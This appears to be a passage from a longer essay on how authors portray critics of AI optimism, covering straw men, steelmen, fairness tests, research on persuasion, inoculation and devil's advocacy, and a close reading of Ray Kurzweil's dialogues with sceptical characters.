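An author makes a straw man of Marcus's objection by having the critic say that AI has stopped improving. A list of new models refutes that, but Marcus had said the opposite. An author makes a weak man by picking a weak complaint that people have really made, such as that chatbots cannot count the r's in "strawberry", then showing a newer chatbot counting them correctly and concluding that the sceptics were wrong. Everything before the conclusion may be true, but it misleads readers, who reasonably assume that an author who answers only one objection has chosen the best one. A hollow man would be a critic who insists that nobody uses chatbots. The author could refute him by citing the 300 million weekly users that ChatGPT had at the time, but that would not answer any real critic.

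### How a steelman can misrepresent

A steelman is the strongest version of an opposing case that an author can construct. An author writing in December 2026 might steelman Marcus's objection as the claim that AI will keep doing worse at open-ended work than at tasks whose answers someone can check. This is a much better objection than the one about strawberries, and Marcus would probably agree with it. But his original claim was about data and computing power. An author who refuted the steelman would not have answered that claim, and readers might never learn that Marcus had made it.

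The substitution is worse when the author finds the real view embarrassing. Suppose an author thinks talk of extinction is silly but respects worries about fraud and accidents. To be generous, the author might turn Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning into a request for better safety testing. The resulting critic is moderate and sensible but barely resembles Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop work on superintelligence altogether.

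Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, collects several complaints from people with unusual views about steelmen, the supposedly improved versions of their arguments that others construct. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that steelmen of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky thought that the steelman is usually weaker than the original. Bensinger himself argues that what someone believes is a question of fact, and that looking for the most creditable answer is a poor way to settle it.

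Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, replies that he usually wants to learn about the world, and that other people's beliefs matter to him mainly as information about it. If someone criticises his ideas badly, he repairs the criticism, because the repaired version may expose a real weakness. Programmers do the same when they accept a colleague's suggestion with their own changes. Davis admits that some people make an argument worse while believing they are improving it. A commenter on Bensinger's essay adds that readers of a philosophy paper that attacks another mainly want to know which conclusions are correct, so the attacker should address any good argument close to the bad one.

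Davis is right when an author is asking whether AI will transform the economy, because a good objection helps wherever it came from, but Bensinger is right when an author claims to have answered the critics. An author can satisfy both of them by labelling a steelman "the best objection I can think of" and not attributing it to anyone.

A steelman can also be unfair to a third party. Aikin and Casey call this kind an iron man. In their example, Lesley Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor in a 2012 television interview how his party could reject all tax increases when its hero Ronald Reagan had raised taxes. Cantor denied that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that the top rate of income tax fell from 70% to 28% under Reagan. That was a better claim than Cantor's, and it made Stahl look careless even though she had her facts right.

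The same thing can happen to people who object to AI optimism. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, recalls the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists because AI would overtake them within five years. If a defender softens this to "AI will help radiologists", the sceptics who rejected his claim seem to have objected to something harmless.

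### Critics without names

In March 2025 the journalist Max Read complained that he could not tell whom several writers were answering when they defended AI against its critics. Newton had named Marcus, but admitted that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". Nate Silver had accused left-wing intellectuals of "smug dismissiveness", apparently based on two tweets. Ezra Klein had urged anyone who still thought powerful AI was not coming to question that belief, but had named nobody who held it.

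The defenders can reply that they were describing a common attitude, not one person's view. Read partly agrees, describing a dismissive mood on social media that often annoys him too. Karpf, who calls himself an AI sceptic, provides better evidence. He says that anyone who combed through his posts could surely find some version of "AI is fake and it sucks", probably written while he was laughing at a headline. So identifiable people do use the slogan, and "hollow man" is mostly the wrong charge.

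Karpf complains that Newton judged a whole camp by its most glib remarks, which amounts to calling Newton's critic a weak man. In his serious writing, Karpf argues that generative AI is real, and dangerous because it does not work as advertised. He compares it to ShotSpotter, a system that police departments bought to locate gunfire. In 2012 the New York Times reported worries about surveillance that assumed the system worked, but in 2024 it reported an audit that found the system wasted officers' time. Newton had sorted critics into those who think AI is fake and those who think it is real and dangerous, which left no place for people who think it is dangerous because it is unreliable.

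One passage in Newton's essay comes close to a hollow man. He sets out the sceptics' reasoning quite carefully: language models only make predictions, making them larger brings diminishing returns, and these limits are permanent. He then adds a "rarely stated" conclusion, that language models are a folly and will soon collapse as the market for NFTs, a type of digital collectible, did. An author who says that critics rarely state a conclusion should quote at least one of them stating it. Newton had some basis for attributing this one to them, since he quotes Marcus predicting that AI "will soon flame out", but Marcus had also told him that AI would definitely improve.

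Progress since 2024 has favoured Newton's view of AI capability over Marcus's, but Newton could be right about AI and still have drawn an unfair portrait. Rejecting his view just because a portrait is unfair would be an example of what Aikin and Casey call the Harry Potter fallacy, which is shouting the names of fallacies like spells instead of discussing the subject. The philosopher Mary Leng describes their term in a review quoted on the blog ayjay.

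### Five tests

Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, point out that you can detect a misrepresentation only if you know what the correct representation is. That can be hard to establish, as the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton observed, because it depends on working out what someone really meant. Five tests make the comparison more manageable:

- Source: does an identifiable person hold this view?
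- Strength: is this the best version that its holders have given?
- Coverage: are the main objections present?
- Recognition: would people who hold the view accept the wording?
- Reply: does the critic press on after an answer, and ever win a point?

The source test catches hollow men. An author passes it if a reader who went looking would find someone who holds the critic's view. The author doesn't have to name that person, because there can be good reasons to omit a name. American presidents, for example, traditionally do not name their opponents in the State of the Union address. Passing the test proves little, however, because someone on social media now holds almost any opinion.

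The strength test identifies weak men, and applying it requires reading the critics' considered work as well as their jokes. Coverage matters when an author claims to have dealt with "the sceptics" rather than a single objection. The educator Benjamin Riley answered Newton's essay with *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, which lists the kinds of people the essay had lumped together, at least nine groups by the programmer Simon Willison's count.

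Recognition is the hardest of the five to apply, but the economist Bryan Caplan has suggested a way to measure it. In a Turing test, a judge converses with a computer and a person, and the computer passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. In a 2011 post on Econlib, Caplan proposed an ideological version, which you pass if you can state opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". He was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals.

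Caplan, a libertarian, offered to enter a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one was not a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians, and Caplan would bet money that he could fool more voters than Krugman. A perfect impostor would still get about 17% of the votes, because voters would be guessing among six people.

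The choice of judges matters a great deal. One of Caplan's readers suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals much more easily than conservatives. If so, an author learns little from like-minded friends who find the invented critic convincing. The judges also should not know who wrote what. The law professor Ilya Somin, another libertarian, wrote some liberal arguments for the test, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he attributed this partly to readers being on guard because they knew his real views. Invented critics face the same problem because the author's name is on the book. A fairer trial would mix the invented critic's speeches with passages by real critics and ask other real critics to identify the invented ones.

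Some authors can pass Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test, which requires presenting an opposing view as convincingly as its supporters would. One of Caplan's readers mentioned Ken MacLeod, a Scottish novelist and avowed Trotskyist. His libertarian characters argue so convincingly that the Libertarian Futurist Society gave two of his novels its annual prize.

Newton's invented critic was less well received. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called the essay one of the most poorly considered that Newton had written, although he granted that parts of it were "dead-on". A reader of Max Read's newsletter, a self-described Luddite who works in technology, said that "AI is fake and it sucks" was not the Luddite view. But the same reader says that AI is fake, meaning that the industry's finances depend on magical thinking. A critic may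 therefore accept the wording of a line and still reject what the author takes it to mean. Riley's description was better received by at least one of the people it covered. He had listed Willison among the "Technical AI Skeptics", who enjoy finding the technology's deficiencies but think its abilities worth understanding, and Willison (2024) wrote that this sounded right.

A critic can pass the recognition test and fail on strength, because people recognise their own careless slogans. A steelman often does the reverse.

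The first four tests work on a single speech, but the reply test needs a conversation. It extends Protagoras's rule that the critic must answer as a real holder of the view would. Newton does fairly well here because he let Marcus write his own lines. When Newton pointed out that GPT-4 had solved problems that earlier models had failed, Marcus replied that companies often train new models on the exact examples that critics have published, and that the models still miss slight variations. He also said that babies double in size every month or two "until they don't", and Newton ended that part of the essay there without a rebuttal.

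An invented critic is probably too gentle if the author's position is word for word the same at the end of a long dialogue. Real objections usually force some change, such as a narrower claim or a better argument, as Philo's did with Cleanthes. But an author who is right doesn't have to invent a defeat for balance.

### Why invented critics fail

The simplest cause of unfairness is that the author wants the critic to lose. A weak opponent takes less work to answer, and defeating one may discredit stronger opponents as well. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander suggested on Slate Star Codex that if people see atheists defeat a terrible argument for religion often enough, atheists may not have to defeat any of the others. The author may not be aware of wanting to win. Karpf, who generally admires Newton's reporting, thinks Newton's sympathy with "the optimists and the builders" influenced how he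 understood the critics.

Even an honest author can invent an unfair critic, because the critic knows only what the author knows. In *Fooling the Victim*, Stevens (2021) imagines a woman called Susan who leaves her job in the early 1970s because of what we would now call sexual harassment. The term does not exist yet, and Susan can give her father only a jumbled account of what happened. He thinks she is complaining about annoying colleagues and tells her that every job has them. He has made a straw man of her reasons, but probably in good faith, because he lacks the concept too. Susan comes to accept his version and begs for her job back.

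The same author writes both Susan and her father, so whatever the author does not understand is missing from both sides. Steelmanning cannot fix this, because the author builds the steelman from the same knowledge, but study can help. Caplan argued that economists of his generation could not get a doctorate from Princeton without learning Krugman's kind of economics, but could easily get one without learning what separates libertarians from conservatives. Newton wrote his essay after a conference in Berkeley that he admitted "felt a bit one-sided". He had spent it among people who thought AI was real and dangerous, and he described the other camp as people who post on social networks and write newsletters. Hume's remedy of having an opponent write the other part is meant to address this lack of knowledge.

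The third cause is that the people represented cannot answer. Stevens quotes Casey's remark that a straw man works especially well "when the victim is not around to respond". Marcus was able to respond, and did so within a day, then again in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* after Newton had defended his essay. According to Karpf, Newton still thought his framing was fair, but the replies let readers compare his account with the critics' own. If an author names nobody, a reply is less likely and easier to dismiss, because anyone who protests has to claim the opinion first, as Mandeville did with Lysicles, and the author can always say he meant someone else.

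### When a simple critic is good enough

Applying all five tests to every text would rule out a lot of useful writing. Aikin and Casey give several examples of distortions that do no harm. A music teacher tells a student that her playing sounds like a tortured cat. Logic textbooks include exercises with arguments that few sensible people would make, to show students the form of the mistake. Someone discussing gay marriage brings up a blogger who argued that if it became legal, nothing would stop him from marrying his box turtle. The speaker picks this argument because it is bad, but does not suggest that opponents of gay marriage have nothing better.

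Aikin and Casey think such devices become fallacies when someone uses them to end a discussion too early or to make opponents look incompetent without good reason. In *Straw Man Arguments* (2022), they therefore class straw-manning as a kind of bad argument about arguments. An author commits the fallacy only by giving a false impression of where a debate stands.

This excuses a beginner's guide that answers only the old objection that computers do what their programmers tell them. Many beginners believe it, and they will follow the rest of the guide more easily once it has been answered. The same reason would have excused Newton if he had said he was answering glib posts, which are common enough to deserve an answer. But he attributed the slogan to the industry's outside critics in general.

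Writers who invent a critic to explore their own doubts have an even better excuse. They hold the objection themselves, at least sometimes, so they can judge whether the wording is right. *In favor of steelmanning* (2023) encourages readers to play with an opposing view and worry less about fidelity. The objection still needs to be strong, because a writer who states a doubt feebly will learn nothing from answering it. The excuse also covers only the writer's own doubts. Writers who have settled those can truthfully say so, but they have not yet answered Marcus or Karpf, who may have different ones.

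## What do invented critics do to readers and groups?

An invented critic can misrepresent real critics and still help readers, for example by making them think about an objection they had never considered, while a faithful one may not change anyone's opinion. The most relevant experiments tested the effects of persuasive messages, distorted arguments, and people who argued against the rest of their group. They mostly used essays, speeches and discussions, so their results may not fully carry over to staged dialogues.

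### Does answering objections persuade people?

Persuasion researchers call a message one-sided if it ignores opposing arguments and two-sided if it discusses them. In 1999, communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe averaged the results of experiments on both kinds in a meta-analysis, separating two-sided messages that refute objections from those that only mention them. His paper *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports that messages that refuted objections were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages across 42 studies (r = 0.08). Messages that mentioned objections without refuting them were slightly less persuasive across 65 studies (r = −0.05). Here r is the correlation between the version people read and how far it persuaded them, so zero would mean the version made no difference. On topics other than advertising, refuting objections also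 made the author seem more credible.

These effects are small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, translate r = 0.10 into a difference of 3 points on a scale like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. By the same conversion, refuting objections makes a difference of about 2.4 points.

O'Keefe and Hoeken's table lists an average effect of almost exactly zero for two-sided messages (r = −0.002, from 107 effects and 20,111 participants). This is consistent with the earlier figures, because the 107 effects combine 42 studies of refuted objections with 65 of unrefuted ones, and the two averages cancel out. The spread of results is more worrying for anyone advising authors. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, ran from −0.277 to 0.273. Mixing refuted and unrefuted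 objections explains some of that width. But O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 30 choices that persuasive writers face, and for 28 of them the interval included both positive and negative values. An author who answers objections should therefore expect a small gain on average and, with some audiences, a loss.

An author who cared only about these averages would refute every objection the critic raised. To pass the reply test in the previous section, an author must let the critic win at least one point, which may make the dialogue slightly less persuasive.

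The studies compared messages that included objections with messages that didn't. They did not compare strong objections with weak ones, so they don't show that a weak critic serves the author better than a strong one. O'Keefe reports that people who think hard about a message are more sensitive to the quality of its arguments, so a weak reply to a strong critic would probably fail with careful readers. He also found that messages that identify their sources are slightly more persuasive than messages that don't (13 studies, r = 0.07). Those sources supported the author's own claims, and naming an opponent might have a different effect, but this research provides no evidence that authors gain by hiding who raised an objection.

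### Inoculation against later critics

A refuted objection can also affect how readers respond to critics they meet later. In the early 1960s the social psychologist William McGuire compared this to vaccination, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for a stronger one. He studied beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal, because he thought people who had never heard a belief attacked would have no practice defending it.

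In a 1961 experiment with Demetrios Papageorgis, about 130 students worked on essays defending such beliefs and, in a later session, read attacks on those beliefs. Agreement averaged about 12.6 on a 15-point scale when nobody attacked the beliefs, and about 6.6 when an attack came without any earlier defence. Essays that only gave reasons for the belief hardly helped, leaving agreement at about 7.4 after the attack. Essays that stated and refuted arguments against the belief kept agreement at about 10.3.

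McGuire and Papageorgis then found that students resisted new arguments almost as well as the ones they had seen refuted. In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains published a meta-analysis of several dozen inoculation experiments, many of them on more controversial subjects. Inoculated people resisted later attacks better than untreated people by about 0.43 standard deviations (r = 0.21), and again it made little difference whether the attack used the refuted arguments or new ones. *Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) tested whether inoculation also protected attitudes on topics it had not mentioned. On two of the three topics, inoculated participants argued back more and changed their minds less than a control group.

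Readers have a reason to care whether an invented critic is fair, because someone who has watched a weak critic lose may argue back harder when a real critic raises a different objection, even a correct one. The comparison with vaccination hides this danger because, unlike a virus, an objection isn't always harmful.

Recent research on inoculation mostly concerns false news. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, which tested games and videos rather than essays refuting particular arguments. Both the games and the videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, and neither made them more suspicious overall. The analysis measured these two effects separately because some researchers had suspected that the games merely made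 people more likely to call any story false.

That is encouraging for people who teach others to recognise manipulation, but it does not justify using a weak invented critic. In those experiments, the researchers knew which stories were reliable and could check whether participants rejected the right ones. A staged dialogue prepares readers to reject whatever objection the author selects, whether or not it is sound. The effect may also fade. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* covers 42 studies with 42,530 participants, but 35 of them measured the results immediately. Those 35 studies provide little evidence of how someone who reads a book by an AI optimist would respond to a real critic a year later.

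### When do readers accept a straw man?

A reader might enjoy the refutation of a straw man without noticing the misrepresentation. The psychologists Bizer, Kozak and Holterman tested this in two experiments published in 2009. Participants read statements attributed to two political candidates. In some versions, the second candidate distorted what the first had said before attacking it. The distortion worked better on participants who had little motivation to think hard about what they read.

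The wording of a straw man also affects how acceptable listeners find it. Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) tested this in three experiments using French material. In the first, people found a straw man more acceptable when it attacked a speaker's argument than when it attacked the speaker's standpoint (the conclusion the argument supports).

Suppose a critic says that governments should slow the development of AI because hospitals are buying systems that nobody has tested properly. An optimist could distort the critic's standpoint by replying, "So you want to ban computers," or distort the argument for it by replying, "So you think hospitals never test anything." If Schumann and colleagues are right, fewer people will object to the second reply, possibly because people remember which side someone is on better than they remember why.

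In the second experiment, people found a straw man containing two arguments more acceptable when the arguments stood side by side than when a causal connective, such as "since", joined them. The connective adds a claim about how the arguments are related, which may give people one more thing to doubt. Readers may therefore accept an invented critic who says "AI makes mistakes. It will never be useful." more readily than one who says "Since AI makes mistakes, it will never be useful," although both make much the same complaint.

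In all these experiments, one speaker distorted what another had said, so an attentive participant could have noticed. Readers of a staged dialogue usually can't, because the author also writes the critic's original statement. The experiments therefore probably understate how easily an invented critic can mislead people who are new to a subject.

### How much should a scripted defeat count?

Readers who don't know the real critics can still ask how much an invented critic's defeat should change their minds. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an answer. Let T mean that the author's thesis is true, and let A mean that somebody answers the critic. Then

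P(T | A) = P(A | T) × P(T) / [P(A | T) × P(T) + P(A | not T) × P(not T)].

The left side is the probability that the thesis is true given that somebody answered the critic. An answer raises this probability only to the extent that answers are more likely if the thesis is true than if it is false.

The following figures are illustrative, and no experiment measured them. A reader starts at 50%. An independent critic raises an objection, and defenders of the thesis manage to answer it 90% of the time if the thesis is true and 30% of the time if it is false. When the reader sees them answer it, the probability becomes

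0.90 × 0.50 / (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%.

Now suppose that the author scripts the critic. Authors rarely write a critic whom they can't answer, so the figures might be 99% if the thesis is true and 95% if it is false:

0.99 × 0.50 / (0.99 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.50) = 0.495 / 0.970 ≈ 51%.

The reader has learned almost nothing from the defeat, because it would probably have happened anyway.

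Adding more invented critics adds little evidence. If a reader treated five scripted defeats of critics as separate pieces of evidence, belief would rise to about 55%, compared with more than 99% for five independent critics. Even 55% is too high, since an author willing to rig one exchange is likely to rig the others.

A win for the scripted critic, by contrast, should lower the reader's belief in the thesis to about 17%. On the same figures, the author's side fails to answer 1% of the time if the thesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. This fits with how people ordinarily take admissions against self-interest seriously. But authors know this, and may let the critic win a point that doesn't matter in order to look fair.

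The model includes the fact that somebody answered the critic but leaves out what was said. A reader who can check the answer can learn from it no matter who wrote the critic, as most of Plato's readers do. If an invented critic says that a sum is wrong and the author works through it correctly, the reader should accept the sum with complete confidence, not 51%.

However, a reader can verify that an answer defeats the objection on the page without knowing whether the author left out a better objection. The reader has to trust the author on that or look elsewhere. For a reader who does neither, the low figure of 51% is a reasonable guide to how much defeating the objection should count.

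### Devil's advocates in groups

In 1587 the Catholic Church established the office of devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints. Its holder might say, for example, that a candidate's miracles were fraudulent. Companies and governments later borrowed the idea for their own decisions, and researchers began testing whether it worked.

In experiments of this kind, participants typically receive an expert's plan and the assumptions behind it, and some also receive a critique. Charles Schwenk, who studied how managers make decisions, found in a 1990 meta-analysis that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice. The evidence was less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic attacks the first plan and proposes an alternative. Valacich and Schwenk later summarized more than twenty years of work in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* and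 wrote that both techniques improved performance over relying on an unchallenged expert.

A more recent experiment by Waddell, Roberto and Yoon used a hidden profile, a problem in which each member of a group has some of the information and the group must combine it to find the best answer. For example, three managers might be choosing between two applicants. Each knows a different strength of the better applicant, but all three know the same strengths of the worse one, so each starts out preferring the worse one. If they discuss mainly the information they all share, they will confidently hire the wrong person.

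Roberto (2012) describes an experiment in which groups worked on a mystery with instructions supplied by the psychologist Garold Stasser. In the experimental groups, the researchers told one member to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently. These groups did much better than the control groups. *Uncovering hidden profiles*, the published account, also reports that groups with a devil's advocate had more affective conflict (personal friction), which might make even the right decision harder to carry out. It adds that similar experiments suggest a smaller benefit when the best answer is harder to uncover.

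### Dissenters who mean it

When the Catholic Church simplified its procedure for naming saints in 1983, it abolished the devil's advocate, who was assigned to argue against candidates. It later heard evidence against Mother Teresa from the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who sincerely thought she was a fraud. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), suspects that Hitchens improved the decision anyway, because sincere dissent makes other people examine the evidence even when the dissenter is wrong.

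Nemeth had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she and her students tested them. In their first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000 to "over $525,000". The researchers chose a case in which everyone would favour a low award, and every participant did prefer less than $150,000.

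The participants thought they were reading one another's arguments, but the researchers had written all of them in advance. Each participant saw two others agree with her. The third, person B, also agreed in some groups. In other groups B argued for a high award, either as her own opinion or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases, so any difference in results between the two had to come from what participants believed about B.

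Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of the position they already held, and seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right.

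An obvious explanation is that people ignore arguments the speaker doesn't believe. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the position she argued, and one known to agree with it. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the researchers typed the same prepared comments in every condition. The participants then suggested as many solutions as they could.

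Sincere dissent led to more solutions than a devil's advocate did, and to better ones on a measure that combined quantity with quality. The kind of devil's advocate made no difference. Even when the advocate believed what she said and everyone knew it, she did worse than a dissenter who said exactly the same things without being assigned to.

The Bayesian model cannot explain this difference. Participants in those two conditions read the same arguments and knew the same facts about the speaker's opinion, so they had practically the same evidence about the problem. Nemeth proposes a social explanation. You can't change the mind of someone playing a part, so you treat the conversation as a performance, whereas someone who persists in an unpopular opinion makes you wonder whether you are wrong. That is plausible, but her experiments show the difference more clearly than its cause.

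Other researchers found a similar difference in an experiment with 201 employees and managers in 67 groups of three, described in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). In some groups all three members preferred the same option before they met, and in others they disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Confidence helped to explain the result, presumably because people feel less sure of themselves when they have just discovered that a colleague disagrees.

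Disagreement does not always help groups, and the first experiment with hidden profiles, in 1985, found no benefit from it. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 135 groups of three choosing among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began in disagreement did better, even when no member had started with the right answer. This supports Nemeth's claim that a dissenter can be useful even when wrong.

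*Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* reports that students benefit more from dissent when their group has an accepting atmosphere. It also concludes from the research so far that natural dissent is more effective than contrived dissent.

### Where the two literatures conflict

Schwenk found that devil's advocates improve decisions, and Nemeth found that they encourage people to defend what they already think. They can both be right about how devil's advocacy ranks overall, because Schwenk compared it with unchallenged advice, whereas Nemeth was mainly interested in how it compared with sincere dissent. It could easily be better than unchallenged advice but worse than sincere dissent.

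The studies also measured different outcomes. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, but a group that lists more solutions won't necessarily pick a good one, and her compensation case had no correct award. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon used a mystery with a correct answer, which is a better test of a decision, but their experiment had no sincere dissenters for comparison.

These findings still conflict. If devil's advocates mostly make people defend their first opinion, groups that use them should not become better at finding an answer that nobody preferred at the start. The results probably differ because of what information members could still share. Waddell's devil's advocates could ask questions that led other members to reveal facts the group needed, while Nemeth's could only send prepared comments to participants who had nothing further to reveal. Role-play may therefore be better at bringing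 out what a group already knows than at making its members reconsider. Nobody can be sure of this until an experiment varies both whether the devil's advocate can ask questions and whether other members have unshared information.

An invented critic is more like Nemeth's devil's advocate than Waddell's. The critic follows a script and can't supply a fact that the author never learned, although writing the part may remind the author of forgotten facts.

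People who play devil's advocate may also argue badly. A book extract in Business Standard, *Creating contrarian teams*, points out that they have little to gain from challenging the majority energetically, so they often let the majority refute them. It recommends bringing in people with different knowledge instead of appointing artificial dissenters. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which devil's advocates struggled to argue for things they did not believe and produced superficial objections. Poor arguing cannot explain Nemeth's results, because she gave everyone the same words. Role-play may therefore weaken the advocate's arguments and, separately, make listeners less open to arguments that are just as good.

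Giving the role to a language model might reduce the first drawback. The same 2026 paper describes a study by Chiang and colleagues in which a model played devil's advocate for groups predicting risks and improved their decisions under the right conditions. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) uses a model in hiring discussions, with instructions to identify the group's favourite applicant and argue for a rival in no more than 75 words, pointing out strengths the group has overlooked and inventing nothing. This suits a hidden profile, where the group's main problem is neglected facts. The model is not instructed to imitate conviction, which Nemeth's experiments suggest would be hard once people knew the objections were assigned.

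Readers of a staged dialogue usually know that the critic is playing an assigned role. They should therefore give little weight to the critic's defeat, but they shouldn't take the objection itself less seriously, since it can be sound even if its writer disagrees with it. Nemeth's participants, however, responded differently to the same objections when they knew that someone was playing a role. If readers do the same, a staged dialogue could make AI optimists more comfortable with their optimism even when the critic's objections are good. Quoting a critic who believes the objection may be better, but a single quotation can't supply eight rounds of objections.

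## Does Kurzweil's cast of critics say what his real critics said?

Ray Kurzweil has written dialogue for sceptical characters since at least 1999, and real sceptics have criticised his books in print over the same period. Few other AI optimists provide as much material for comparing the two. Kurzweil made his name as an inventor of speech- and text-recognition systems. He predicts that around 2045 machine intelligence will exceed ours so greatly, and merge with it so closely, that human life will change beyond recognition, an event he calls the Singularity.

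Kurzweil (2005) says in *So what is the singularity?* that he likes the conversational style because it is easy to follow, and that he always includes dialogues in his books. He doesn't claim that the dialogues answer his critics, so a simple questioner would be excusable as long as readers don't think they have heard his real critics' objections.

### Molly, Ned Ludd and a machine from 2048

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil talks to Molly, a reader who reports on her life from various points in the coming century. The programmer John Walker, in Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*, calls this a "trans-temporal chat". Molly returns in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) with other speakers. Jolly, in *The Large and Small Powers of Ten*, lists an environmentalist called Bill, Sigmund Freud, two bacteria (one of them a futurist) and Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker for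 whom the Luddites were named. A few speakers were living people, and in the book's acknowledgments Kurzweil thanks Bill Gates, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for permission to include their dialogues. These three had a chance to object to their lines, but none of them was a leading opponent of his forecasts.

Kurzweil is harder on himself than one might expect in the conversation that closes the first chapter. Molly, speaking from 2004, points out that keeping her biological body will use matter and energy very inefficiently. Kurzweil's character, Ray, replies that she needs only a tiny fraction of what is available and that keeping her will be worthwhile, just as people today try to preserve the rain forest. Molly says this is what she was afraid of, since she thinks we still have "a little bit of it left". She expects to end up like an endangered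 species. Ned adds, "Or extinct ones," and nobody answers either of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued twenty years later that a superintelligence would have uses for the resources we live on. Ray has shown only that sparing Molly would take few resources, which matters only if the machine already aims to spare her. Molly's remark about the rain forest makes the same point less exactly, and Kurzweil deserves credit for writing it.

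Kurzweil also gives himself an unfair advantage through George, a machine intelligence speaking from 2048 who can reassure Molly by describing what has already happened. When Charles Darwin suggests that machines will quickly design their own successors, George confirms that in 2048 this is "certainly the case". When Molly worries about losing the animals and plants, George reports a consensus on keeping them. A real critic would not accept these reports as evidence, because they are fiction.

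The casting is unfair as well. In the most serious of his six lines, Ned says that humans will become contented pets instead of free people, and he credits this to Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs. The objection is just as strong when a machine-breaker quotes a murderer, but fewer readers will want to agree with it. A reader in 2005 could have found a similar fear in Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had argued in *Wired* in 2000 for giving up some dangerous research. The five tests in the section on unfair critics miss this problem because they cover only what a critic says, not who says it.

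### Fifty-one questions

In the question-and-answer text, Kurzweil answers an unnamed questioner instead of Molly, and he does so in his own voice, so a reader can hold him to every reply. The text has fifty numbered questions and an unnumbered one, on the limits to exponential growth, inside answer 37. The unnumbered question is labeled 37b in the table.

| What the questioner does | Questions | Count |
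|---|---|---|
| Asks for information or restates a point | 1–8, 10, 11, 16–25, 29, 31, 39, 40, 48 | 25 |
| Makes a joke in Kurzweil's support | 35 | 1 |
| Raises a new objection | 9, 12, 13, 26–28, 30, 32, 37b, 41, 43–46, 49, 50 | 16 |
| Presses after an answer | 14, 15, 33, 34, 36–38, 42, 47 | 9 |

A few of these questions could go in another row. In question 28, for example, the questioner calls Kurzweil's picture utopian, which might be a compliment. Still, about half the questions challenge him, a far larger share than in Anselm's dialogue with Boso. But the questioner follows up only five of the sixteen objections and drops the rest after a single answer.

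The best stretch is questions 12 to 15. The questioner asks how Kurzweil can be so sure when progress on particular projects is unpredictable. Kurzweil grants this but says the overall result is predictable. In question 13, the questioner brings up old forecasts that now look ridiculous. Kurzweil answers that those forecasters generally had no sound theory of how technology evolves, whereas he has made accurate predictions for over twenty years. The questioner then returns to the earlier answer and asks how the whole can be predictable if no single part is. Kurzweil says the overall trends are remarkably precise, and the questioner asks, "But how can that be?" Kurzweil waits until this point to explain that nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but that the laws of thermodynamics let us predict the behaviour of the whole gas very reliably.

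Here Kurzweil, like Cleanthes when Philo presses him, gives a better argument the second time. A well-informed critic would then have challenged the comparison with a gas. A gas is predictable because it contains an enormous number of molecules whose unpredictable movements mostly cancel out. There are far fewer technology projects, and a single event, such as a recession or a physical limit on shrinking transistors, can affect many of them at once, so their deviations may add up instead of cancelling. Kurzweil has a partial reply in answer 45, where he says that information technology grew smoothly through wars and depressions. But the questioner never raises the problem, and question 16 moves on to the impact of these developments.

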